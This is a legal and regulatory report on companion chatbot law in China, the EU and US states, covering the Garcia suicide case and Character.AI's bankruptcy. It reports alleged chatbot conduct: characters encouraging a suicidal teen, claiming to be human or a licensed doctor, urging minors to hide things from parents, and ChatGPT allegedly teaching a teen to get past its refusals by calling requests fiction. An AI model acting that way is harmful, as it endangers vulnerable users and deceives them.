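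A company that looks only at the low fines in the Measures could also underestimate the penalties for mishandling chat data, because other laws take precedence. For serious breaches, the Personal Information Protection Law allows fines of up to 50 million yuan, 250 times the highest fine in the Measures, or 5% of the previous year's turnover.

The regulator's campaign against "bad personas" is the best-known enforcement action since July. It is unclear whether the authorities have since fined a provider under Article 30. Even so, the threat of enforcement has probably had an effect, as the closures at Tencent, ByteDance and Alibaba suggest.

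### The EU: no filing, but larger fines

Each EU country has at least one market surveillance authority, which checks products against EU rules and enforces Article 50. These authorities can demand documents, inspect premises without warning, and order a company to correct its product or withdraw it from the market. The Commission's AI Office also has a role when one company makes both the general-purpose model and the app built on it. Hollowmere licenses its models, so it would deal mainly with national authorities.

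The maximum fine for breaching Article 50 is €15 million or 3% of worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher. For small and medium-sized enterprises, the lower of the two applies. A company generally counts as one if it has fewer than 250 employees and either a turnover of no more than €50 million or a balance sheet of no more than €43 million. Authorities must consider how serious the breach was and how long it lasted, so most fines should fall well below the maximum.

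As of early December 2026, no authority appears to have announced an investigation of a companion provider under the AI Act. Article 50 has applied for only four months, so it is too early to judge how strictly authorities will enforce it. Italy's €5 million fine on Replika's maker came under the GDPR, which allows fines of up to €20 million or 4% of turnover for the most serious breaches and has no lower cap for small firms.

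Hollowmere still has to produce documents under other EU laws. The Digital Services Act requires it to publish a yearly report on how it moderates its public catalogue. The GDPR probably requires a written assessment of the risks of storing intimate chats. If that assessment finds a high risk that the company can't reduce, the company must submit the assessment to its data protection authority.

### Public protocols and yearly reports in California

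California's SB 243 requires operators to publish their crisis protocols and, from 1 July 2027, to send the state's Office of Suicide Prevention a yearly report. The report gives the number of crisis referrals in the previous calendar year and describes the operator's measures for responding to suicidal users and preventing harmful replies about suicide. It must not identify any user, and the office will publish the data.

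The child-safety package that the governor signed in September adds a second set of duties. Ashurst Perkins Coie's *Chatbot rules continue to evolve in California and Colorado* lists documented risk assessments and a published child safety policy among the requirements for companion chatbots available to children. These would give the public more information than a referral count. A company with an impressive policy can still run a poor filter, but the independent audits in the package could reveal this.

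California's SB 243 relies on private lawsuits for enforcement. It doesn't create a separate penalty for the attorney general to seek, although the state's general law on unfair business practices may allow the attorney general to seek penalties. In New York, the attorney general, rather than private plaintiffs, enforces the state's first companion law and can seek up to $15,000 for each day of a violation.

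### Colorado's draft rules

Colorado has written the most detailed rules of any state. Its Chatbot Safety Act takes effect on 1 January 2027 and forms part of the state's Consumer Protection Act, which generally allows civil penalties of up to $20,000 per violation. The August draft from the Colorado Department of Law explains how the attorney general would interpret the act, and several of its provisions would change Hollowmere's design.

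An app would have to show adults a notice at the start of their first chat each day and at least every three hours during continuous use, unless it always displays one. Neither a short pause nor a switch to another character would restart the three-hour clock. The rule on pauses would fill a gap in New York's law. For minors, the notice would have to stay on the screen in type at least as large as the largest text there, so Hollowmere's small "AI" badge would not be enough.

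Under the draft, an inconclusive age check couldn't justify treating someone as an adult, and a company couldn't make government ID the only way to prove age. The department would consider whether a user consistently took the child's part in parent-child scenes when deciding whether a company had deliberately ignored signs that the user was a minor. This test makes more sense for a general assistant than for Hollowmere, where an adult might play a king's daughter for weeks. The company would need to record why it treated such a user as an adult.

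For minors, memory of past chats and training on their data would be off by default. Badges and login streaks would count as rewards, which the act restricts when a company gives them at unpredictable intervals to increase use.

The yearly report to the attorney general would be much more detailed than California's. Besides the number of crisis referrals, operators would have to give the total number of conversations and the share of referrals that involved a real risk of suicide or self-harm. These figures would make it harder to present a large number of false alarms as a success. The draft is less exact about missed crises, because operators would have to explain how they find and measure them but could choose their own metrics.

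The report would also include the number of minors the company had first mistaken for adults, and the number of adults it had mistaken for minors. It would give the number of reports of sexual content reaching minors and how long the company took to resolve them. If the department asked for supporting records, the company would have to supply them within 30 days. A company could adapt a report written for another state and add anything missing in an appendix, so Hollowmere could use its California report.

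Seyfarth's *Colorado Releases Proposed Rules for Its AI and Chatbot Safety Laws* (2026) warns that companies may have to build new measurement systems before January. The draft rules appear to contain a mistake, because the first report is due by 1 July 2027 but must cover the whole of 2027.

The department issued a revised draft on 6 October and held a hearing on 26 October. The revision kept the January start, according to Crenshaw's (2026) *Comments on the Interim Draft Rules Implementing the Automated Decision-Making Technology Act*, written for the US Chamber of Commerce. The attorney general promised to focus at first on "egregious and intentional violations", but Crenshaw objected that the promise isn't binding and asked for at least twelve months after the final rules appear. Other business groups also wanted more time, according to Law360's *Colo. AI Rules Face Calls For Longer Compliance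 Window*. The privacy group EPIC, the Consumer Federation of America and the children's group Fairplay asked for stronger rules.

The businesses have a good argument about timing, since no final rules appear to have been published by early December, less than a month before companies would have to follow them. But the act will still apply in January, and its basic duties have been public since the spring.

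### The Federal Trade Commission's inquiry

The Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which enforces US consumer protection law, opened an inquiry into companion chatbots in September 2025. It ordered Alphabet, Character.AI, Instagram, Meta, OpenAI, Snap and xAI to provide information on how they make money from engagement, develop and approve characters, test for harm to children, enforce age limits and use personal information from chats.

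The FTC issued the orders under its power to study industries, so they didn't accuse anyone of breaking the law. Such studies can take years, though the FTC can use what it learns in later cases. No report or enforcement action from the inquiry appears to be public as of early December 2026. CBS News' *FTC investigating Anthropic, OpenAI and other companies over potential AI risks* describes a broader investigation, reported in September 2026, that is separate from the companion inquiry.

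The FTC can act against a companion company without a new statute, for instance if the company deceives users about privacy. The agency usually can't fine a company for a first deceptive practice, but it can seek more than $50,000 per violation of the federal rule on collecting data from children under 13.

### The cost of one missing notice

Suppose that for 100 days from 2 August 2026, Hollowmere forgets to tell users that its characters are AI. The company has 120 employees and a worldwide turnover of €50 million. Nobody suffers physical harm, and every authority imposes its maximum penalty. In California, 1,000 users show that the missing notice misled and injured them, and each wins the $1,000 minimum that Olshan's *Looking ahead to 2026* describes. One euro is worth $1.15 or 8 yuan.

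| Where | Calculation | Greatest exposure |
|---|---|---|
| China | Highest fine for a serious case without harm to life or health | 100,000 yuan (€12,500) |
| EU | 3% of turnover, because the lower cap applies | €1.5 million |
| New York | $15,000 a day for 100 days | $1.5 million (€1.3 million) |
| California | $1,000 for each of 1,000 users | $1 million (€870,000), plus lawyers' fees |

The maximum EU fine depends heavily on the company's size. If Hollowmere had 1,000 employees and the same turnover, it would no longer qualify for the lower cap and could be fined up to €15 million.

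California's figure is the least certain. The statute sets damages per violation but doesn't define how to count violations. The total could reach $100 million if a court counted every night on which those 1,000 users received no notice, or it would be zero if nobody could prove an injury.

The Chinese figure covers only the fine. If the Chinese version brings in a tenth of Hollowmere's turnover, an order to stop the service would cost the company €5 million a year in revenue, or 400 times the fine. Hollowmere could probably avoid such an order by restoring the notice as soon as the regulator complained.

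## Lawsuits over character apps and over the new statutes

Fines go to governments, so families who want compensation for a child's death or injury have to sue. Several American families have sued Character Technologies, the company behind Character.AI. In the best-known case, *Garcia v. Character Technologies*, a federal judge ruled on whether the suit could go ahead, and the parties later settled before trial. States have since brought their own cases, and the company is now bankrupt.

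### The death of Sewell Setzer

Sewell Setzer III began using Character.AI in April 2023, when he was 14. He talked mostly to characters from *Game of Thrones*, especially Daenerys Targaryen, and some of the conversations were romantic or sexual. Within months he had withdrawn from his family and quit the school basketball team. He wrote in his journal that he couldn't go a day without the Daenerys character. A therapist, who didn't know about the app, diagnosed anxiety and a mood disorder. In February 2024 his parents took away his phone. Five days later he found it and told the Daenerys character he was coming home to her, and the chatbot's reply encouraged him. He died by suicide shortly afterwards.

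This account comes from the *Order* (2025) of the US District Court for the Middle District of Florida and rests on the allegations of his mother, Megan Garcia. The defendants asked the court to dismiss the case before anyone had tested the evidence, so Judge Anne Conway had to assume that the allegations were true.

Garcia sued Character.AI in October 2024. She also named its founders, Noam Shazeer and Daniel De Freitas, and Google, their former employer, which both had rejoined. Her claims included product liability, negligence, wrongful death and deceptive trade practices. On 21 May 2025, Judge Conway dismissed a claim for intentional infliction of emotional distress but let most of the others proceed.

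### Whether an app can be a defective product

Under strict product liability, a manufacturer pays for harm caused by a defective product even if it took reasonable care. American courts usually don't extend this rule to ideas. In 1991, for example, a federal appeals court rejected a product liability claim from readers who had relied on a mushroom guide and fallen seriously ill. The defendants argued that Character.AI wasn't a product either.

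Conway treated the app as a product for some purposes. According to Law360's *Google, Character.AI Can't Escape Suit Over Teen's Suicide*, she allowed claims about defects in the app but not claims about "ideas or expressions within the app". Garcia could therefore challenge weak age checks, but not the mere fact that a character talked about death.

That distinction is harder to draw when a design choice takes effect through a character's words. Garcia objected that characters stuttered, said "uhm", appeared to type and insisted that they were real people. A jury could see these as design choices, since the company built and trained the system that produced them, but Sewell encountered each one as part of a character's dialogue. In Hollowmere, the missing exit button would clearly be design and the vampire's opinion of the miller clearly expression, while a vampire's plea for the user to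 stay would fall somewhere between the two.

### Whether a chatbot's output is speech

Character Technologies also argued that the First Amendment barred the whole case. The company called its characters' output "pure speech", according to the National Constitution Center. Its lawyers warned of a "chilling effect" on the AI industry, WUFT (2025) reported.

Conway agreed that the company could rely on its users' right to receive speech, much as a beer seller had once been allowed to defend its customers' rights. But the company also had to show that the output was speech, and she found its reasoning on that point inadequate. It had compared chats with its characters to interactions with video game characters and with other people on social media, both of which courts have protected. Conway wanted the company to explain how they were similar. In *Brown*, the violent video games case, the Supreme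 Court had relied on the fact that games communicate ideas through plot, dialogue and the player's interaction with a virtual world.

Conway wrote that she was "not prepared" to hold that the output was speech "at this stage", so the company could have raised the point again with better arguments. Courthouse News overstated her ruling when it reported that she said the company's language models "are not speech".

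Critics thought she should have decided the question. A post on Eric Goldman's blog, *Addiction Lawsuit Against Character AI Can Proceed*, described the court as clearly uncomfortable with new legal questions. The free-speech group FIRE urged immediate review by a higher court. The critics have a good argument for role play in particular, because a person wrote the character card, another person is writing half the story, and readers have a right to fiction whether or not they know who wrote it. However, no human chose the sentences that Sewell read, and Justice Amy Coney Barrett suggested in a 2024 case that constitutional protection may weaken when an AI makes the choices.

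Garcia's fallback argument was that even if the outputs were speech, the First Amendment wouldn't protect the kind that led to her son's death, according to Law360's *AI Chatbot Is A Product, Outputs Not Protected Speech, Mother Contends* (2025). A ruling that the outputs were speech would therefore have made her case harder but not necessarily ended it.

### Section 230

Under Section 230 of the Communications Decency Act of 1996, an online service can't be treated as the publisher of information that someone else provided. This protects a forum from most claims over what its members post, but a company can still be sued over content it helped create or develop.

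Character Technologies didn't make Section 230 its main defence, and the May 2025 ruling doesn't settle whether the law protects a chatbot's output. The defence looks weak for a chatbot. Ron Wyden and Chris Cox, who co-wrote the law, have said that it doesn't cover what generative AI writes. Garcia also alleged that even user-made characters depend mainly on the company's programming and training data.

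Hollowmere might have a stronger Section 230 defense against a claim about the vampire's card itself, because a user wrote the card and the company only displays it in the catalogue. The card influenced the vampire's replies, but Hollowmere's system wrote them, so Hollowmere was at least partly responsible for creating them. No appeals court appears to have decided how Section 230 applies to a character that a user defined and a model plays.

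### Causation, and Google's part

A plaintiff has to show that the death would not have happened without the defect, and that it was a foreseeable result. Courts have traditionally been reluctant to hold anyone else liable for a suicide, because they saw the person's own act as breaking the chain of causation. At the dismissal stage, Garcia only had to allege a plausible connection.

At trial, she could have relied on the chat logs, the journal entry and the fact that his decline followed his use of the app. The defence could have pointed to his diagnosis and the recent loss of his phone, and argued that he was already unhappy and had turned to the app for comfort. Studies of thousands of users can't determine which explanation is right for one person. Jurors might also have asked whether a safer design would have changed anything, for instance one that stopped the story and showed a crisis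 line when he first mentioned suicide.

Google argued that it had neither made nor distributed Character.AI, but Conway let two theories against it go forward. The first treats Google as the maker of a defective component. Garcia alleged that Google had contributed intellectual property to the app and supplied computing power without which the app couldn't have existed. Her allegation that the founders had used technology similar to a model they once developed at Google was not enough. The second theory is aiding and abetting, which requires actual knowledge of the wrongdoing and substantial help. To show knowledge, Garcia relied on internal Google research into the dangers of its own language models. To show help, she relied on cloud services that Google had tailored to the start-up's needs.

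A company that supplies a model to an app like Hollowmere looks fairly safe under Conway's reasoning if it sells the same model to everyone on standard terms. It is more exposed if it helps build the app after its own staff have warned about the risks.

### What the settlement left undecided

In January 2026, Garcia settled with the company, its founders and Google. The defendants also settled four other cases that families had brought in New York, Colorado and Texas, according to ABC17 News, and the terms were not available. One of the Texas families had alleged that, after their 17-year-old complained about limits on his screen time, a character expressed sympathy for children who kill their parents.

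The Florida court dismissed Garcia's case after the parties agreed to settle, but gave them 90 days to finalise the agreement or reopen the case, according to JURIST's *Google and Character.AI agree to settle lawsuit linked to teen suicide* (2026). Jones dates the final dismissal to October.

The settlement binds only the people who signed it. No jury decided whether the app was defective or caused Sewell's death, and no appeals court reviewed what Conway had said about speech. Other judges can follow her reasoning but don't have to. No later appellate ruling on a character app appears to have resolved these questions by early December 2026.

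### The defence that it was only a story

American courts have often rejected claims that a work of fiction or art led someone to kill themselves or others. The main exception discussed below involved a live broadcast rather than fiction.

| Case | Work | Who won | Main reasons |
|---|---|---|---|
| *Weirum v. RKO General* (1975) | Radio contest in which teenagers raced to find a disc jockey | Family of a motorist who died | The station urged listeners on as events unfolded, and an accident was foreseeable |
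| *McCollum v. CBS* (1988) | Rock songs | Record company and singer | Listeners understand that lyrics aren't literal instructions |
| *Watters v. TSR* (1990) | *Dungeons & Dragons* | Publisher | It had no reason to foresee a player's suicide |
| *James v. Meow Media* (2002) | Video games, a film and websites | Makers | A school shooting wasn't a foreseeable result, and ideas aren't products |
| *Wilson v. Midway Games* (2002) | *Mortal Kombat* | Maker | The game was protected speech and not a product |

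A character app resembles both groups. Like the game publishers, Hollowmere offers stories that most people enjoy without harm. But the publisher of *Dungeons & Dragons* did not know who was playing or how they felt, while Hollowmere's software reads every message and replies within seconds. If a user has said that he wants to die and the vampire character then invites him to, the case looks much more like the radio contest.

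Conway never ruled on whether a fictional setting excuses what a character says. The case in *Garcia* went ahead even though the setting was plainly fictional: Sewell wrote under invented names to a queen from a television series. His last exchange with her shows why the fictional setting might not have helped the defense at trial. Within the story, "home" was a place where the two characters could meet. A disclaimer that everything characters say is made up can remind a user that the queen isn't real, but it doesn't help the software interpret what he means by going home.

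Companies can also defend themselves by pointing to a user's fictional framing. In August 2025, the parents of Adam Raine, a 16-year-old Californian who had died by suicide, sued OpenAI. They allege that ChatGPT told him he could get answers it would otherwise refuse by saying they were for a story. OpenAI has denied responsibility and argued that he broke its terms by getting around its safeguards. That argument is weaker if, as his parents say, the chatbot suggested the method. In China, the developers of Alien Chat similarly but unsuccessfully argued that users had led the conversations.

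### The state cases

Under consumer protection law, a state can argue that a company misled the public or treated users unfairly, and ask a court to order the company to stop. The state doesn't have to prove that an app caused a particular death.

On 8 January 2026, Kentucky sued Character Technologies and its founders. According to Jones, the state alleges that the company failed to get verifiable parental consent for children under 13, then used what minors confided to improve its model and concealed this. Bloomberg Government's *Kentucky Lawsuit Offers Blueprint for States to Sue AI Chatbots* reports that the state wants a permanent injunction, civil penalties and the company's profits. By mid-October, Kentucky's was still the only suit by an attorney general, according to Bot Mutiny's *Character.AI Bankruptcy* (2026).

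Pennsylvania's State Board of Medicine took a different route on 1 May, when it went to court over a character that allegedly claimed to be a licensed doctor. The board doesn't have to show that anyone followed bad advice, so it avoids most of the difficulties in *Garcia*. The fictional setting could still matter. A village doctor who treats plague victims in Hollowmere isn't practising medicine, but his fictional role makes little difference if he tells a user that he is licensed in Pennsylvania and recommends a dose for her real illness.

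Other states had investigated without suing. The Minnesota Attorney General's *Attorney General Ellison asks court to protect children and consumers* (2026) lists allegations that characters exposed young users to sexual and violent conduct, encouraged them to take illegal drugs and commit crimes, and told them to hide content from their parents. The states had been negotiating terms with the company but had not reached an agreement when it filed for bankruptcy. No court has made a finding on these allegations.

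### The bankruptcy of Character Technologies

Character Technologies filed for bankruptcy in Delaware on 12 October 2026, citing high costs, potential liability from litigation and its dealings with regulators. It was losing $8 million to $9 million a month, according to The News International's *Character.ai sells app and ongoing business for $24.7M cash in bankruptcy auction* (2026). Losses on that scale would have threatened the company even without any lawsuits, so *Garcia* does not by itself explain the bankruptcy.

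Bankruptcy automatically pauses most private lawsuits against a company. Governments can generally continue to enforce consumer protection law, but they can't collect money outside the bankruptcy process. The company is seeking to sell its assets "free and clear" of claims, according to its *Chapter 11 Update and Transaction Notice* (2026). If the judge approves, people with claims for past harm would mostly have to seek payment from the sale proceeds and any insurance instead of from the new owner.

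Two days after the filing, 40 attorneys general gave the court notice of nine conditions for any sale. Rijo (2026), in *Character.ai faces 40 attorneys general over who can buy its users' chats*, and Bot Mutiny describe them. The buyer would have to:

- check ages by more than a typed birth date
- restrict open-ended chat for minors
- remove characters that pose as therapists, doctors or lawyers
- keep crisis safeguards
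- run a privacy programme
- let users opt out of advertising for their whole account
- train models on chats only as far as users and parents had validly agreed
- let all users delete their data before the sale
- stop making misleading claims about safety and about whether characters are human

Several of these conditions resemble duties in the state companion laws, but a sale order would bind the buyer everywhere, including in states without such a law. The Illinois Attorney General's *Attorney General Raoul Seeks Consumer Protections in Character.AI Bankruptcy* (2026) justifies the request on the grounds that the company restricted minors' access voluntarily, so a buyer could reverse the restriction. *Character.ai sale contract omits 40 attorneys general's user data conditions* (Rijo, 2026) reports that the draft sale contract left out all nine conditions.

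The choice of bidder made the states more suspicious. On 14 November, the company selected Smirks and Pangs Acquisition, which had been incorporated the day before, to make the opening offer. It then asked the court to keep the identity of the bidder's financial backer confidential, according to *Character.AI will auction chats from 2.1 million minors' accounts Tuesday* (Hong, 2026). The News International has since identified the backer as Octave Fund I, an investment fund.

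The states object most strongly to the transfer of private chats. Bot Mutiny's *Character.AI Chat Sale* (2026) reports that each chat is linked to a user's profile and that the data includes risk scores the company gave to users it had flagged. The Oregon Department of Justice's *AG Rayfield Challenges Plan to Auction Off Character AI Users’ Private Chats* (2026) warned that the opening offer wouldn't have required a buyer to honour requests to delete data. The states rely on the company's promise not to sell personal information, but Bot Mutiny points out that the company's privacy policy also allowed it to transfer user data. A privacy ombudsman has been examining the sale since 18 November.

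The company answers that nobody is buying the data for its own sake. In *Character.ai Announces Successful Completion of Section 363 Sales Auction*, it says the chats will move with the platform so that users can keep their characters and histories. The sale leaves out under-18 accounts, which is a real concession, but the states say that the company lacked adequate age checks from 2022 to 2025 and probably recorded many minors as adults. The buyer would still get the chats of a 14-year-old who claimed to be 20, and presumably those of someone who joined at 16 and has since turned 18.

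The states also want the court to exclude models trained on improperly obtained data. They cite Federal Trade Commission cases in which companies had to destroy such models, including a 2022 order against the owner of a weight-loss app for children. The remedy would be drastic here because a character platform is worth little without its models. The company has reportedly told the bidder that it kept records of which data it used to train each model, and those records could show whether a narrower order would work.

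At the auction on 1 December, Smirks and Pangs won the platform with a bid that included $24.7 million in cash. Disney won a $20 million licence to some of the technology, which does not include the app or the chats. Together, the two cash sums would cover only five or six months of the company's recent losses, so little may be left for people with claims against it. The company expects to complete both sales around the end of the month if the judge approves them.

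### Suing under California's SB 243

Garcia had to argue that an app was a product and that its design was defective. A plaintiff under California's SB 243 does not have to argue either point, because the statute sets out operators' duties. The plaintiff has to show a violation and an "injury in fact" that resulted from it. A successful plaintiff can get an injunction, legal fees, and the greater of actual damages or $1,000 per violation.

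A Californian would have a strong claim if Hollowmere had no crisis protocol and she told the vampire that she wanted to die, got a threat in reply and ended up in hospital that night. A 16-year-old who never saw the three-hour reminder and overslept would have a clear violation but a doubtful injury. Someone who complained only that Hollowmere failed to publish its protocol would find it hard to show any injury.

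SB 243 took effect in January 2026, so it couldn't have helped Garcia. It doesn't replace older claims, and a family can bring those alongside a claim under the statute. Another California law that took effect the same day bars the defense that the AI acted autonomously. A company can still dispute causation, and it may try to send an adult's claim to private arbitration if its terms of service require that. No court appears to have published a judgment on an SB 243 claim yet.

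### Challenges to the companion laws

As of early December 2026, no court appears to have ruled on whether any of the twelve state companion laws is constitutional, and most of the laws haven't taken effect. Challenging a whole statute is difficult because the Supreme Court told courts in *Moody v. NetChoice* (2024) to consider the full range of a law's applications before striking it down. Challenges to single provisions are more promising, though some provisions are much less likely to be struck down than others.

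AI notices are probably the requirement most likely to survive a First Amendment challenge. Under *Zauderer v. Office of Disciplinary Counsel* (1985), a state can generally require businesses to disclose uncontroversial facts if the disclosure helps prevent deception and isn't too burdensome. "You are talking to an AI" fits that description well. Washington's rule against chatbots claiming to be human is more vulnerable when applied to a character whose claim deceives nobody.

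Whether reporting and risk-assessment requirements survive in court depends on what companies have to write. In 2024, the federal appeals court that covers California blocked a requirement that social media companies explain how they define and moderate categories such as hate speech. It also blocked a requirement that companies assess whether their online services might expose children to harmful material. SB 243 requires a yearly count of crisis referrals, which involves much less judgement about content. The risk assessments in California's September package could face the same objection as the blocked assessment requirement, depending on their wording.

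New York's twelve prohibitions for minors seem the most open to legal challenge. A rule that a fictional character can't seem alive or have feelings restricts what a story may contain, and *Brown* protects minors' access to stories. *Paxton*, the age-check case, helps the state only with sexual material. New York could reply that it is regulating a simulated relationship, as states regulate addictive design. That reply has some support, because in 2025 the same appeals court let California enforce most of a law on addictive social media feeds for minors.

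All of this depends on whether a chatbot's output is speech, which *Garcia* left open. If it isn't, New York needs only a rational reason for its list. Companies therefore have a strong interest in establishing that it is speech, and a challenge to New York's law would give them a more attractive case for arguing this than a lawsuit over a child's death.

### Civil claims in China and the EU

No Chinese or European court appears to have awarded damages over a death linked to a companion chatbot. In the closest Chinese precedent, the Beijing Internet Court held an app company liable for violating a celebrity's personality rights after users created AI companions with his name and picture. The company said that users had uploaded the material, but the court found that the company was more than a neutral host because it had designed the system that organised the material and turned it into a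 companion. China's Supreme People's Court published the decision as a model case in 2022. The reasoning resembles that of the later criminal judgments on who produces a chat, and it would make Hollowmere responsible for a singer character written by a user.

A Chinese family suing over a suicide would probably have to prove fault. In a recent case about false information from a chatbot, the Hangzhou Internet Court treated generative AI as a service and not a product, so strict liability didn't apply.

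The EU's new Product Liability Directive expressly treats software, including AI, as a product, so a European parent with a claim against a new companion app won't have to argue that point, as Garcia did for months against Character.AI. The directive covers products put on the market after 9 December 2026, and member states have until that date to write it into national law. A family could claim for death or for medically recognised psychological harm without proving that the company was careless. Courts can order a company to disclose evidence, and can presume a defect or a causal link if the technology makes proof excessively difficult and the claim is likely to be right.
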